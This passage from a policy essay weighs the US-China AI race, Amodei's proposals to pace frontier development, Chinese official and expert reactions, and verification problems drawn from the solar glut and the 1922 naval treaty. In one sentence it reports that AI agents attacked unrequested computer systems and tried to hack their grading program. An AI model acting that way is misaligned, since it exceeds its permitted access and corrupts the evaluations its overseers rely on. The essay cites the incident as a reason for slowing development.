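The argument for racing is that a lead could bring military power and wealth before rivals could respond. More capable AI might break into computer networks, help design weapons or speed up scientific research. If it could also do most AI research, a short lead might grow into a long one. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

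Senior American politicians agree that America's rank in AI matters. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters reports on two of them. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted AI companies held accountable but also wanted America to stay ahead.

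Amodei adds that a company with a large lead can be more cautious, because it can slow down without being overtaken. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months, according to Epoch AI. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese ones continued as before, the gap would close in 14 months, and safety researchers would have gained seven extra months. Amodei would like to gain "an extra year or two". Graylin estimates the gap at two or three months, in which case the same slowdown would gain only that much time.

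Chinese companies might slow down if American ones did, because they learn partly from American models. Amodei would also tighten restrictions on chips and distillation to hold Chinese companies back. Unless they slow down for at least one of these reasons, America's lead is too short to give Amodei the time he wants.

A lead of a few months may also not be very useful in war. Graylin notes that the American armed forces can take more than a year to approve a model for highly sensitive work, and that they reportedly planned operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. Intelligence agencies could probably use a new model for cyberattacks sooner. A surprise attack would also invite retaliation, which Graylin says is why nobody has used nuclear weapons in war for 80 years.

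### The case against racing

People who oppose racing often point first to who benefits from the idea. Graylin says its loudest supporters are AI companies and their investors, who want light regulation and public money. OpenAI, for example, cited China's lead in electricity when it asked for tax credits and faster permits. Graylin also points out that China already regulates AI more heavily than America does, though opponents of proposed rules often argue that America can't slow down because China won't.

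A self-interested argument can still be correct. Some of the same companies have begun to ask for limits on themselves that could reduce their sales. Karpf is suspicious of this too. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, the company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public, so limits that preserved its lead would benefit it.

A stronger objection is that talk of a race can create one. Transformer dates American fears of losing to China to 2017, when Beijing announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. The United States then imposed restrictions, and China later began an urgent drive to make its own chips, which people in Washington now cite as evidence of the race. Each government could describe its own actions as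 defensive.

The objection is more convincing about the urgency of China's chip drive than about the whole rivalry, since Beijing already wanted to stop depending on foreign chips. Neither objection rules out a real danger from falling behind. In the game above, a country that holds back alone gets the worst score in both versions with a shared danger. The critics therefore need to show that the danger is small or that China would hold back too.

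### Proposals to slow down

In late 2026, the leading proposal to slow AI came from one of the companies building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a 2023 proposal to pause AI made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Amodei's view changed because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

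Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and check that they kept them.

Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then set out principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. It still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

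Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, identify the practical problems with slowing down. The companies would first need to agree on what to limit, such as the abilities of models, the computing power used to develop them or the share of that power spent on research. They would also need a way to detect cheating, but the methods are still at an early stage. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for such tools. The American government could require every company to take part, or it could use competition law to stop them from coordinating at all.

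President Trump has shown little interest in limits on AI. In September he wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Later that month, he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as instructions to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

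At a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed on one small measure, setting up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding, but it places no limits on either side. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported a week later that President Trump had turned down calls for broader cooperation.

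### How China has responded

Many Americans who worry about AI still oppose slowing down. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets out their reasoning: America ought to slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. Thompson adds that people who make this argument often admit they know little about China.

Official reactions seem to support them. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's essay "fearmongering", and Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Chinese experts quoted by Qi said that both the Americans who want to slow down and those who don't are trying to contain China.

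But the essay Beijing was responding to did more than propose a slowdown. In it, Amodei also asked for tighter export controls and described the Chinese Communist Party as a danger. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) finds that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Americans talk about China and hardly touched on pacing itself. Outside government, many Chinese commentators were sceptical of Amodei's motives or doubted that the plan would work. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told the researchers in conversation that they were increasingly worried and increasingly interested in pacing.

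Chinese leaders see dangers in AI. The minister of state security listed six, including a threat to the political regime, on the weekend Amodei's essay appeared (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). At the September summit, Xi Jinping said AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

Others want to go faster. In *'Speed up their pace'*, Stan (2026) reports that Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said Chinese companies could not yet see the risks that American companies describe and should build faster. In *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, Faisal (2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount".

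The private conversations are weak evidence of what Beijing would sign, since people who talk to American researchers about AI safety may be unusually interested in it. The public statements are also a poor guide, because officials were unlikely to welcome a slowdown that came with new restrictions on China. Leicht and Singer report Singer's view that Beijing's position may change when Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. Xu's remark fits that view. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, then in early 2027 they could begin to show the behaviour that alarmed American companies in the summer of 2026. If Beijing remained confident after several serious incidents at Chinese companies, that would count against Singer's view.

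### What the solar glut implies for agreements

Beijing's campaign against involution left much of the solar surplus in place, even though the government could change the law, direct state banks and inspect any factory. A shared interest in cutting back was not enough even under one government, and America and China have no government above them to enforce a deal.

That doesn't make an agreement on AI impossible. The solar campaign had to change the behaviour of many companies and provinces, whereas two governments and a fairly small number of companies control most of the chips that can train the strongest models. Beijing also wanted economic growth from the solar industry and never pressed as hard as it could have. It has been firmer with AI. Graylin notes that the Chinese government reviews models before public release and has restricted purchases of Nvidia chips, even though this slows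 Chinese developers.

China's experience with solar also suggests that governments should agree on limits for data centres before companies build them. Chinese companies stopped building most new solar factories but kept the existing ones open. An owner who has already paid for a data centre would be just as reluctant to leave it empty. Both countries are adding data centres quickly, so a limit would become harder to negotiate each year.

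Inspectors could count much of the world's AI computing capacity, because large data centres are visible from the air and need big power connections, and their owners keep records of the chips they buy. But inspectors would learn less from this than from measuring a solar factory's capacity, which is nearly all a rival needs to know about it. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model, and better algorithms let a company do more with the chips it has. Inspectors would also need to know how the chips were being used, which companies and governments would be reluctant to reveal.

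The two countries would also want different things from a limit. America has about five times as many advanced computing clusters as China, so if both froze their capacity, China would be accepting a permanent disadvantage. If both accepted the same ceiling, America would have to shut down most of its clusters or let China build many more. A cap on all computing would also interfere with the factory and hospital uses that matter most to Beijing. China would lose less from a limit on the largest training runs or on AI that improves itself, but American companies lead in that work and would probably want something in return for giving it up.

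In 1922 America, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleship tonnage to a ratio of 5:5:3. Battleships were easy to count, but many Japanese officers resented their country's lower limit, and Japan left the treaty system in 1936. An AI agreement that fixed China's share of the world's chips at today's level would give Beijing the same reason to leave.
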